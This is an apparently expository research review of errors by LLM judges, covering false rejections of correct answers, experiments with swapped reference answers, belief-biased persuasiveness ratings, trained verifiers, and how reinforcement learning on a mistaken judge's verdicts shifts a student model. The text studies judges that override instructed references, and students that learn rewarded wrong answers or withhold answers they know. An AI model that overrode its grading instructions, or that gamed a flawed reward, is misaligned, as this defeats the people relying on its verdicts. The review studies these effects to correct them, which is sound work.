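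A judge's wrongful rejections make up a larger share of the correct answers than of all its verdicts. In *Beyond Case Law*, 72% of the answers were correct, so the wrongful rejections amount to 15% of the correct answers. An average of the five rows would mean little, because the tasks and standards differ so much. The judges in these audits graded against reference answers, so the table doesn't measure how often a judge rejects correct answers when it has only its own knowledge.

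### Apparent false rejections that were justified

Audits can also overcount false rejections. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted errors in source documents to test whether judges would catch them. One set of passages said that attendance in the WNBA, the American women's basketball league, rose 48% in Caitlin Clark's first season. The researchers changed this to 35% and had candidates use the altered passages to answer a question about attendance. The judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) saw only the original passages and had to flag any factual error in the answer.

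An automatic label recorded whether each answer repeated the planted error. If a judge flagged an answer that avoided the error, the flag looked like a false alarm, or false rejection. By this measure, the judges raised false alarms in 209 of 1,087 verdicts, or 19%.

A human reviewer then examined 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none. In 22 cases the judge had caught a different, real error in the answer. In two the automatic label was wrong, and one case was unclear. In one of the 22, the answer avoided a planted error about the SEC, the US financial regulator, but said that recent SEC changes had affected how companies report leases. The source attributed the relevant accounting rule to a different body, so Grok was right to flag the answer.

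One person reviewed only 25 cases, chosen to cover different kinds of answer, so the review cannot show how common genuine false alarms are. Even if the cases had been a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 12% with no genuine false alarms among them. This is the 95% upper limit given by the rule of three, which is about 3/n after n cases with no events.

The judges could also check the answers against the source, so they had little need to rely on their own beliefs. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), all three judges flagged errors more precisely with the source than without it. The absence of genuine false alarms therefore may not hold for judges that grade from memory.

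Other audits have found similar faults in their own labels. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that a few apparent false rejections were of code that passed its tests but was wrong. *LazyMem* found 19 questions with faulty reference answers. Before blaming a judge's beliefs for a rejection, someone therefore has to check by hand that the answer was correct by the standard the judge was told to apply.

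### Tracing a rejection to a mistaken belief

Once a person has confirmed that the judge rejected a correct answer, an auditor can look for a mistaken belief in four steps:

1. Ask the judge the question in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation that contains neither the candidate's answer nor the earlier verdict. Otherwise the judge may copy the candidate's answer or defend its own verdict. Asking several times helps to distinguish a stable belief from a guess.
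2. Compare the judge's answer with the verified truth. If the judge answers correctly every time, a mistaken belief probably did not cause the rejection.
3. Read the reason the judge gave for rejecting the answer. If a belief was responsible, the reason should normally mention it. A complaint about format or missing detail suggests another cause.
4. Have the judge grade the same answer again with a verified reference in the prompt. If it now accepts the answer, it probably lacked the right information the first time.

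For the question about Malta, there would be strong evidence that the judge held a mistaken belief if it named George Vella every time it was asked, rejected Myriam Spiteri Debono on the grounds that Vella was president, and accepted her name when given the reference answer.

No single step is enough. The first two show that the judge has a mistaken belief, but not that it used that belief when grading. The reason the judge gives in the third step can be misleading. In 21 of POLLUX's errors, the reasoning was mostly plausible but the verdict did not follow from it. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, a third of the false rejections came from judges that misread the answer, either criticising code that did not exist or saying a feature was missing when it was there.

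A judge may change its verdict by chance, so in the fourth step the auditor should also repeat the grading without the reference and measure how often the verdict changes. Only the first step can show whether the judge lacks knowledge or holds a false belief.

If the judge still rejects the answer when it has the reference, either the wording is the problem or the judge is overriding the reference. To check the wording, the auditor can submit the reference itself, word for word, as the candidate's answer. If the judge rejects it, a difference in wording can't be the reason. Lee and colleagues instead replaced the original reference with one that matched the judge's own belief. The judges graded about as accurately as they had with the original, which suggests that they could follow the instructions and went wrong mainly when the reference contradicted their beliefs.

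An auditor also needs to test the judge on questions where it accepted a correct answer. If the judge is wrong about 40% of the questions on which it rejected correct answers and 35% of those on which it accepted them, its beliefs explain few of the rejections, although the 40% figure alone would look like strong evidence that they were the cause.

The number of false rejections caused by judges' firm false beliefs is still unknown. No published audit appears to have sorted false rejections by whether the judge knew the answer and then traced their causes. Lin and colleagues came closest with their question-by-question comparison, but a judge's wrong answer there may be a guess rather than a firm belief.

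### Why a low overall rate can hide a high one

A judge may reject nearly every correct answer that contradicts its mistaken beliefs and still have a low false-rejection rate overall, because those answers can be a small part of the total. Let w be the share of correct answers that contradict a mistaken belief of the judge, a the rate at which it rejects them, and b the rate at which it rejects other correct answers. Then:

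overall false-rejection rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 correct answers contradict a judge's mistaken beliefs, and the judge rejects 18 of them. If it also rejects 2% of the other 980, or about 20 more, its overall rejection rate is 3.8%. That rate would not stand out among the published audits, even though the judge rejects 90% of the correct answers that contradict its mistaken beliefs.

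In *SLMJury*, a small group of questions could have little effect on the average. TruthfulQA supplied 684 of the 32,412 questions, and the two candidates gave 824 correct answers to them. A judge that rejected all 824 would lose at most 1.3 percentage points of overall accuracy. Phi-4 did not do this, since it graded 86% of the TruthfulQA answers correctly, but a reader could not have ruled out such a failure from the overall score alone.

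A random sample is a poor way to find this problem. If 2% of correct answers contradict one of the judge's mistaken beliefs, a sample of 200 correct answers will contain about four such cases, too few to estimate how often the judge rejects them. It is more efficient to have the judge answer all the questions itself, compare its answers with verified ones, and audit the questions it got wrong as a separate group.

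A judge's consistency does not show how often it rejects correct answers. A judge that wrongly rejects Spiteri Debono's name every time is perfectly consistent. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that measuring false-rejection rates requires verified labels, which cannot be replaced by a reliability coefficient, a measure of how consistent a set of scores is. Errors that cluster together can even raise the coefficient. The paper recommends reporting false rejections and false acceptances separately, both overall and for each line of a grading checklist.

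The overall rate can also change when the candidate changes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's false-rejection rate from answers that people have also graded, which makes it possible to correct the judge's scores. But an estimate from one candidate's answers may not hold for another's. Suppose a more knowledgeable candidate replaces the one in the example, and 10% of its correct answers, rather than 2%, contradict the judge's mistaken beliefs. With the same judge and the same a and b, the overall false-rejection rate rises from 3.8% to 10.8%.

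## Experiments in which the reference answer contradicts the judge

A verified reference corrects a mistaken judge only if the judge applies it. To test whether judges do, Lee and colleagues gave them false references in an experiment first released in January 2026. Many judges overrode these references, and some rejected answers that plainly agreed with them. In most of these cases the judge's belief was true and the reference was false, the reverse of what happens when a mistaken judge rejects a correct answer. A smaller part of the experiment covers cases where the judge's belief was false and the reference was correct, and there the judges seem to have followed the reference much more often.

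### Swapping the references

The questions came from four public datasets. NQ-Open contains questions that people typed into Google, SciQ has science questions, PopQA has mostly "who" questions, and FreshQA includes questions about facts that change over time. The team sampled 1,000 questions from each of the first three and 452 from the August 2025 edition of FreshQA.

They then replaced each question's original reference with a false one. In a random swap, the false reference was an answer of the same type from another question in the dataset, so a person replaced a person and a number replaced a number. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a mistake that someone might make. For the question of who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup, the original reference is Gianluigi Buffon. The random swap is Joyce John II, who was not a footballer, and the plausible swap is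 Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper.

GPT-4o wrote two candidate answers to each question, one agreeing with the original reference and one with the swapped reference. Each judge graded both answers against both references, which gave four pairings:

| Reference shown to the judge | Candidate's answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
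| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct |

The right verdict depends only on whether the answer agrees with the reference. Thirteen models served as judges: three OpenAI GPT models, three Llama models and seven Qwen models. They used the grading prompt that OpenAI published with SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The prompt has the judge grade each answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted".

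For N questions there are 2N verdicts with the original references and 2N with the swapped ones. The main measure is the difference in accuracy between the two:

accuracy = right verdicts / 2N

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

Suppose a judge gets the first three pairings right but rejects Joyce John II in the fourth, because it relies on its stored knowledge that Buffon won. Its accuracy on this question is 100% with the original reference and 50% with the swapped one, a gap of 50 percentage points. If it also accepts Buffon in the third pairing, its accuracy with the swapped reference is zero and the gap is 100 points. A judge that ignored the reference and always graded by the truth would have this maximum gap on every question.

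### Two ways to override a reference

On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. A judge that tossed coins would score about the same, but GPT-4o was rejecting nearly everything. The last two columns below, calculated from the paper's breakdown by pairing, separate the two possible errors with a swapped reference:

| Judge (SciQ, random swaps) | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the original answer against the swapped reference | Rejected an answer matching the swapped reference |
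|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 16.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 76.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 8.2% | 1.2% |

(For the larger reasoning model the breakdown implies an accuracy of 84.5% with swapped references, slightly below the 85.2% in the main results.)

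GPT-4o and the ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B mostly behaved as if an answer had to match both the reference and their own beliefs. No answer can do that when the reference is false, so they rejected both candidates. The small reasoning model mostly behaved as if matching either one was enough, so it accepted both candidates.

This difference matters when the judge's belief is false and the reference answer is correct. The first habit would make the judge reject correct answers because they contradict its belief. The second would make it accept wrong answers that match its belief, while still accepting correct ones. The accuracy gap counts both errors the same way, so it can't show which one a judge is prone to.

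A judge that grades poorly can also have a small gap. With plausible swaps on SciQ, the gap was 9.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 22.0 for GPT-4o. But Llama accepted more than half of the plausible wrong answers even with the original reference in its prompt, so swapping the reference made less difference.

Plausible swaps usually produced smaller gaps than random ones. On PopQA, for example, Llama-3.3-70B's gap was 13.5 points with random swaps and 0.2 with plausible ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that random swaps conflict more strongly with the judge's knowledge, but the reference "Lehmann" contradicts the answer "Buffon" just as directly as "Joyce John II" does. It may matter more that a judge can easily rule out a man who never played football as the winner of a goalkeeping award. A true reference that contradicts a judge's mistaken belief will normally be a plausible answer, so the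 plausible swaps are the better guide to how such a judge would behave.

The gaps were generally largest on SciQ and smallest on PopQA. The paper's explanation is that models know basic science firmly, and that a swapped name still fits a "who" question, while a random swap in SciQ can put an unrelated scientific term where the answer should be. Unrelated terms cannot fully explain the pattern, because GPT-4o's gap was also largest on SciQ when the swaps were plausible.

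### Model size and reasoning

Lee and colleagues conclude that the fault does not disappear as judges become more capable. Their results support this for model size alone, but not for models trained to reason at length before answering. These are the gaps in percentage points:

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 | 48.0 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 27.6 | 41.1 | 11.3 |
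| Qwen-2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.3 | 15.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 30.4 | 49.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 24.2 | 57.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 23.7 | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 14.6 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Among models that do not reason at length, larger ones followed the reference no more closely than smaller ones. However, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B had a much smaller gap than the ordinary version. Larger size also seems to help reasoning models, since the gap on SciQ with random swaps was 40.0 points for the small reasoning model and 13.8 for the large one.

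GPT-5, also a reasoning model, had a gap of at most 2.8 points on any dataset, so a model available in August 2025 could follow a false reference almost every time. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all the judges lost substantial accuracy, or with its view that the fault is a fundamental limitation of current judges. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways besides reasoning, so comparing the two cannot establish which difference helped.

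### Famous names and settled facts

The team also tested whether the fame of the name in the false reference matters. They replaced the names of people in the original references with names from PopQA, using the 50 people with the most Wikipedia page views and the 50 with the fewest. For example, the famous Dwayne Johnson replaced John Hurt as the actor who played the Elephant Man in the film, and the obscure Jeong Ji-u replaced Karpal Singh as Ramkarpal Singh's father. Every judge had a larger gap with famous names than with obscure ones, on both NQ-Open (359 questions) and PopQA (585 questions).

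A judge's training data probably includes enough about Dwayne Johnson's films for the judge to rule him out, but the judge has little basis for rejecting a name that rarely appears in that data.

FreshQA labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The judges' average gap was small for fast-changing facts and larger for stable ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that judges hold weaker beliefs about facts that change often, and so are more likely to follow the reference. If so, a judge that learned an outdated fact may be easier to correct than one that learned a popular misconception about a stable fact. For example, a judge might accept a reference naming Malta's new president more readily than one stating that red does not enrage bulls.

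Plausibility has a similar effect when models answer questions. In *What Is Seen Cannot Be Unseen*, an earlier version of *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told three small models to answer only from a supplied passage and ignore what they already knew. Qwen2.5-7B chose the right option 78.8% of the time when the passage agreed with its beliefs, 63.0% when the passage contradicted them plausibly, and 56.5% when the contradiction was absurd. The figures for Mistral-7B were 65.3%, 46.9% and 43.5%. The third model, OLMo2-7B, showed smaller differences on far fewer questions. The task was multiple choice, but grading against a reference also requires a model to put the supplied text before its own knowledge.

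### Prompts that tell the judge to obey

Lee and colleagues tried four ways of making GPT-4o follow the reference. The first was a direct instruction to grade only by the reference and not to use outside knowledge. The second added worked examples in which the false answers about the World Cup goalkeeper served as references and the prompt graded matching answers as correct. The third was chain of thought, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The fourth took a majority vote over several such chains. These are GPT-4o's gaps, in percentage points, under each prompt:

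| Dataset and swap | Standard prompt | Direct instruction | Worked examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| FreshQA, random | 32.8 | 21.5 | 28.4 | 35.0 | 39.6 |
| NQ-Open, plausible | 13.0 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
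| SciQ, plausible | 22.0 | 20.2 | 26.6 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| PopQA, plausible | 10.9 | 10.4 | 12.4 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| FreshQA, plausible | 8.4 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The direct instruction reduced the gap by 8 to 15 points with random swaps, but by less than 2 points with plausible ones. Worked examples slightly widened the gap with plausible swaps on every dataset.

Chain of thought reduced the gap on all four datasets when the swaps were plausible. With random swaps, it reduced the gap on PopQA but widened it on the other three, most of all on SciQ, where it rose from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Since accuracy with the original references cannot exceed 100%, accuracy with the swapped ones was at most 33.8%. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%, so GPT-4o must have accepted at least 32% of the answers that matched the original reference but contradicted the swapped one. Under the standard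 prompt it accepted 14.5%, so it graded by what was true instead of by the reference more often when it wrote out its reasoning.

The team read 50 of these chains, all from random swaps where GPT-4o had been right under the standard prompt but wrong when it reasoned. In every one, GPT-4o had read the reference and openly overrode it. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the swapped reference was Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate had repeated the error and that the right answer was Shere Khan, and it marked the candidate incorrect. Because the team selected cases where GPT-4o had gone wrong, the sample doesn't show how common such overrides are.

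The results with plausible swaps support letting the judge reason in ordinary grading, where most references are true and all should be plausible. They also fit better with the small gaps of the reasoning models. But GPT-4o remained far below GPT-5's level on SciQ even when prompted to reason, so prompting a model to reason may be a poor substitute for training it to.

The wording of the basic grading prompt mattered at least as much as these remedies. With a prompt taken from earlier research on grading, GPT-4o's gaps on SciQ were 74.3 points for random swaps and 44.0 for plausible ones. A developer who changes the prompt should therefore retest how well the judge follows references.

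### When the reference is right and the judge is wrong

In the swapped conditions, a judge that overrides the reference is usually factually correct. These results therefore show that judges resist false references when they know the correct answer, but they do not directly show whether a judge with a false belief would resist a true reference.

The paper contains an error in its account of how the researchers selected questions. For the random, plausible and popularity swaps, the main text says they kept only questions on which each judge's own answer disagreed with the original reference. If so, every judge would have been mistaken, or at least have disagreed with the answer key, on every question in the main experiment. But a footnote and the appendix give a different rule for the plausible swaps, under which the researchers kept only false references that all thirteen judges had identified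 as incorrect.

The question counts fit the second rule. Llama-3.1-70B's own answer disagreed with the original reference on only 118 of the NQ-Open questions, so the rule in the main text would have left at most 118 of them, but the experiment used all 1,000. Probably the researchers checked that the judges disagreed with the swapped reference, and the main text names the original one by mistake.

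Another part of the experiment, the Evaluator-Knowledge swap, involves judges with mistaken beliefs. The researchers asked each judge the questions directly and selected those on which its answer disagreed with the original reference. They then used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. For example, if FreshQA asked for the president of Malta and the judge answered "George Vella", that answer would replace the original reference, Myriam Spiteri Debono.

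On NQ-Open, the gap in this condition was close to zero, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the swapped reference agreeing with the judge's belief. But the gap compares grading with the swapped reference to grading with the original, and here the original contradicts the judge. If judges graded well when the reference matched their own answer, a gap near zero means they graded about equally well when it didn't. This would suggest that judges usually follow a correct reference even when they believe a wrong answer, which weakens the paper's broader claim that judges put their own knowledge first whenever it conflicts with the reference.

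There is another possible reading, because a judge can also have no gap by grading badly in both conditions. The paper gives an example in which the question asks for a word that means separation of church and state. The original reference is "separationism", and GPT-4o's own answer was "secularism". A judge that treated the two words as synonyms would accept both answers whichever reference it had. Its accuracy would be 50% each time, and its gap would be zero. (The example has a second problem, since the candidate sentence meant to match "separationism" never uses the word.)

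The paper does not give accuracies for these questions alone, but its other figures limit how badly the judges can have done. With the original references, GPT-4o rejected 53 of the 1,000 NQ-Open answers that matched the reference. Its own answer had disagreed with the reference on 327 questions. Even if all 53 rejections fell among those 327, GPT-4o accepted the matching answer on at least 274 of them, or 83.8%. The same calculation is possible for the other datasets, assuming that the researchers drew the disagreements from the same questions and reused the same candidate answers:

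| GPT-4o | NQ-Open | SciQ | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 452 |
| Its own answer disagreed with the original reference | 327 | 96 | 355 | 200 |
| Answers matching the original reference that it rejected, all questions | 53 | 9 | 40 | 14 |
| Lowest possible acceptance rate where it disagreed | 83.8% | 90.6% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Acceptance rate for answers matching a plausible false reference | 71.2% | 60.5% | 74.4% | 79.9% |

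The rates in the fourth row are worst-case estimates, and the true rates are probably higher. Even these estimates are well above the rates in the last row, where GPT-4o judged answers that matched a plausible but false reference. GPT-4o seems to have been much more likely to follow a reference that corrected it than one that misled it.

GPT-5 did better still, accepting all 452 FreshQA answers that matched the original reference, including those to the 115 questions it had answered differently itself. On the other three datasets, its lowest possible acceptance rate was between 98% and 99%. Across all thirteen judges and four datasets, the smallest of these lower bounds was 79%, for Qwen-2.5-7B on NQ-Open.

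One explanation is that judges can recognise a correct answer they did not produce. Another is that many of their wrong answers are guesses, which they give up easily. Either would fit Krumdick and colleagues' finding that human references restored most of GPT-4o's agreement with people on questions it had got wrong.

Some of the disagreements between judges and reference answers probably do not reflect false beliefs. GPT-5's own answer disagreed with the original reference on 351 NQ-Open questions, while the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B disagreed on 169. The smaller model is unlikely to know more, so part of the difference may come from ambiguous questions, outdated references or the way the researchers compared answers. These figures also do not separate firm misconceptions from guesses. A judge could accept 90% of correct answers on the questions it got wrong and still reject most of the correct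 answers that contradict its firmest beliefs.

The calculation puts an upper limit on how many correct answers the judges rejected, but not on how often they accepted their own mistaken answer despite a correct reference. The main experiment doesn't show how often that happened, because its wrong candidates were mostly not the judge's own answers. The near-zero gap on NQ-Open suggests that such acceptances were uncommon there, but only if the judges also graded well when the reference was their own answer.

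### Ratings that follow the judge's beliefs

Some judges may override a reference because the answer sounds harmful, not because they believe another answer. Sun and colleagues describe a question about whether someone can treat a toothache at home without a dentist. The supplied passage said yes, and recommended polishing the tooth with sandpaper and applying motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", and the candidate repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked it incorrect, citing the danger of the advice. The candidate gave the required answer but added much that the reference did not mention, so this is a less clear example of a judge's belief conflicting with the reference.

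In a sample of 50 graded answers, the same researchers found a kappa of 0.79 between GPT-4o and human graders, compared with 0.90 between the human graders themselves. They conclude that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge. But with so few answers, the uncertainty is larger than the difference. If about half the answers were correct, the 95% margin of error on the 0.79 alone would be about ±0.17.

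In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' beliefs influenced their ratings in a task where truth was not supposed to count. They asked 15 models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments on a scale from 1 to 7. Their dataset contains 27,756 arguments about 1,263 claims, which were matters of opinion, misinformation or harmful statements. The simplest items were assertions without evidence. One model gave 1 to the statement that drinking bleach can cure COVID-19, and 6 to the statement that it cannot. Human raters gave both statements 1, because neither offered an argument.

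Every model favoured the assertion it had reason to believe. For harmful claims under the first of four prompts, the average difference ranged from 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B to 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B. The largest average difference in any category was about 3.4 points. None of the four prompts removed the effect for harmful claims or misinformation, not even the one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. Telling the model to set agreement aside strengthened the effect in 35–43% of the conditions.

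Zahraei and colleagues examined the explanations that models wrote after giving bare assertions a score of 5 or more. In 88% of them, the model wrote that the statement lacked support but justified the high score on the grounds that the statement was generally accepted as true. Another 11% referred to a vague scientific consensus, and 1% cited specific studies that the argument had not mentioned.

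A model might rate a true statement highly because it is true, rather than because the model believes it. To test whether beliefs affect ratings, the team invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model, OLMo-3 7B, on about 1,000 documents praising him. Its ratings of bare statements in his favour rose by about 1.2 points on average, and its ratings of strong arguments against him fell by slightly more than 1 point. Training on 836 critical documents had the opposite effect. Since Anvik does not exist, the model could not have become better informed about him, so the training caused the change.

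The averages are a better guide than the largest individual changes, some of which were 6 points, because the model's ratings seem to have been erratic before training. For example, it gave 1 to "Soriel Anvik is smart" and 7 to "Soriel Anvik is educated", though neither statement offers any evidence.

A judge of rhetoric should ignore whether a claim is true, so any influence from its beliefs is an error, even when those beliefs are correct. A judge of factual answers, by contrast, should care about truth, and without a reference answer it has only its beliefs to go on. The rhetoric ratings also have no reference answer to constrain the judge. A shift of 2 points out of 7 on a vague quality such as persuasiveness therefore doesn't predict how often the same model would reject "Myriam Spiteri Debono" when that name is the reference answer.

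In a follow-up test closer to reference-based grading, the team had seven models check facts against an authoritative document that supported a false or harmful claim. On the project's website, Zahraei and colleagues report how strongly the models' beliefs overrode the document when the claim was misinformation: 90% for Gemma-2-9B, 89% for Llama-3.1-8B, 84% for Qwen2.5-7B, 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for OLMo-3-7B. As in the swapped-reference experiment, the models' beliefs were correct. Developers also train models not to endorse misinformation, so refusing to endorse it may reflect that training as well as a factual belief.

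The Anvik experiment suggests a more direct test of mistaken judges. Researchers could train a model to hold a false belief about an ordinary fact, then have it grade correct answers with and without a true reference. They would know what the judge believed and could vary how often the training documents repeated the false claim. This would show whether a firm misconception is harder to correct than a guess, which the Evaluator-Knowledge results cannot show.

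### Judges trained to apply a reference

Another remedy is to train a model, often called a verifier, specifically to compare answers with references. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built three verifiers with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They collected more than 1.3 million answers from over 50 models, together with the questions and reference answers. Other language models filtered out the easy cases, and people graded the disputed ones. The team trained the verifiers on examples with known verdicts, including correct answers written in unusual notation and cases designed around errors that earlier judges had made.

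On the team's own benchmark of difficult cases, the trained verifiers beat much larger general models:

| Judge | Accuracy, all subjects | Accuracy, knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 92.8% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 95.1% |

The benchmark comes from the same collection as the training data, which favours the new verifiers, although the team made sure the two sets did not overlap. On the hard part of VerifyBench, which another group created, their advantage was smaller but still clear. CompassVerifier-32B scored 89.7%, and DeepSeek-V3, a large general model, scored 81.8%.

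Results from an even smaller verifier, xVerify, support the idea that comparing answers takes little knowledge of the subject. Its developers trained it to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts. It has only half a billion parameters, so it must store far fewer facts than GPT-4o, yet it graded 87.1% of the answers to knowledge questions correctly, compared with 79.8% for GPT-4o. However, it was less adaptable, and failed to follow the instructions when Liu and colleagues tried it with VerifyBench's own prompt.

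These scores do not show whether training fixes reference override, because the main results group answers by subject, type and correct verdict, not by whether the reference contradicts the verifier's beliefs. A verifier could improve a great deal by learning to recognise equivalent formulas and still reject a name it thinks is wrong. The swapped-reference test would measure reference override directly. Lee and colleagues propose training judges on examples where the right verdict requires setting aside their own knowledge.

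Answer keys contain errors, so a judge that always follows the key will grade some answers wrongly. GPT-5 accepted 98.8% of the SciQ answers that matched a randomly chosen false reference, so it would repeat almost any mistake in the key. GPT-4o did not always follow the false references in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment.

Whether a judge should override the reference answer depends on which of them is wrong more often. Suppose that 2% of 1,000 reference answers are false, that the judge is wrong about 10% of the questions, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The reference will be right and the judge wrong on 98 questions, and the reverse will be true on 18, so the judge should defer to the reference. If the judge is wrong about only 1% of the questions, those numbers become about 10 and 20, and the judge is right about twice as often as the reference when only one of them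 is right.

A judge could flag a reference answer as doubtful and still grade by it. The SimpleQA prompt has no option for this, so a judge can record a disagreement with the reference only by grading against it. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this with a third label, "invalid", which covers questions with incorrect reference answers but also responses that are cut off or repetitive. With a separate label for doubtful references, a person could check only the flagged questions, which in the example with the weaker judge would be about 116 instead of 1,000.

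## What models learn when trained on a mistaken judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model, called the student, answer questions, turns a judge's verdicts into rewards, and adjusts the student's weights so that rewarded answers become more likely. A false rejection makes one grade wrong, and during training it also makes the student less likely to give the correct answer again. The student can also become less accurate on questions the judge never graded.

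### How a rejection changes the student

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained students to answer short factual questions, or to say "I don't know" when unsure. The student answered each question eight times. An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always earned 0.5. The training method then compared each reward with the average for the group of eight:

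advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + 0.0001)

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and answers with a negative one become less likely. Suppose the student gives the capital of the Roman Empire as Rome six times and says "I don't know" twice:

| | Judge accepts "Rome" | Judge rejects "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "Rome" | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for "I don't know" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
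| Group mean | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Advantage of "Rome" | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Advantage of "I don't know" | −1.73 | +1.73 |

The false rejection reverses both advantages, so the student learns to refuse. If the judge also accepts a wrong answer, training can reinforce that answer instead. A judge that believes George Vella is still president of Malta would reward his name and not Myriam Spiteri Debono's, and the student could learn the outdated answer even if it could already give the current one.

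If all eight answers are "Rome", the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, whether the judge marks them right or wrong. So when a student is sure of an answer, training on that question does not directly teach it to refuse. It could only learn to refuse that question from training on other questions.

### Lenient and strict judges

Yue and Vance trained two student models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in 814 runs. Each run used 750 questions from one of three public datasets and tested the student on about 750 others. Their main judges were four open models with 9 to 13 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families. The judges saw no reference answer. Each judge estimated the probability that the student's answer was correct and accepted it if the probability exceeded a threshold.

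At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted 62–87% of the untrained students' answers on PopQA, including 18–55% of the wrong ones. Answering pays better than refusing whenever the judge is more likely than not to accept, so students of a lenient judge learned to answer nearly everything. To teach them to refuse, the researchers raised the thresholds until each judge accepted only about 50% or 35% of answers. They also tried an intermediate threshold at which the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. These are the results for Llama with the Qwen judge on PopQA:

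| Judge's threshold | Answers accepted before training | Rewarded wrong answers learned, per 100 training questions | Known answers withheld, per 100 new questions | Wrong answers, per 100 new questions | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 9.7 | 0.1 | 18 | 81.7 |
| 0.80 | 64% | 5.4 | 12.0 | 6 | 81.0 |
| 0.94 | 49% | 1.8 | 29.7 | 2 | 74.3 |
| 0.98 | 37% | 0.5 | 41.4 | 0.4 | 69.0 |

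True reward is what the student would earn on new questions if every verdict were right, on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama scored 80.7 before training and 83.7 after training with the answer key. With the two strictest thresholds, it scored lower than it had before training. The Qwen student knew fewer answers and had more to gain from refusing. It did best when the judge accepted about half of its answers.

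The trade-off was similar with the other judges. Across all four judges, the two students learned 7–19 rewarded wrong answers per 100 training questions at the lenient threshold and withheld at most 2.4 known answers per 100 new questions. At the strictest threshold, they learned about one wrong answer per 100 training questions but withheld 20–44 known answers per 100 new questions.

Much of this loss follows from strictness alone. If a judge accepts a share A of all answers and a share ρ of them is correct, then even a perfectly informed judge must reject at least this share of the correct ones:

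minimum false-rejection rate = 1 − A / ρ

About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were correct, so a judge that accepts 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the correct ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). The four judges accepted slightly different shares, so their rejection rates for correct answers ranged from 56% to 59%. Their knowledge and beliefs could affect only which correct answers they rejected.

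Most of these rejections came from doubt rather than a firm false belief. The Qwen judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, just short of its strictest threshold. On TriviaQA, another of the datasets, the judge answered many of the questions itself. Among those where it had rejected a student's correct answer, its own answer was right 81% of the time when the student was Qwen and 67% when it was Llama. The student learns only from the verdict, so a firm false belief that led to the same rejections should have the same effect. Such a belief could also cause rejections at a lenient threshold, where doubt alone does not.

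### How twelve verdicts removed a category

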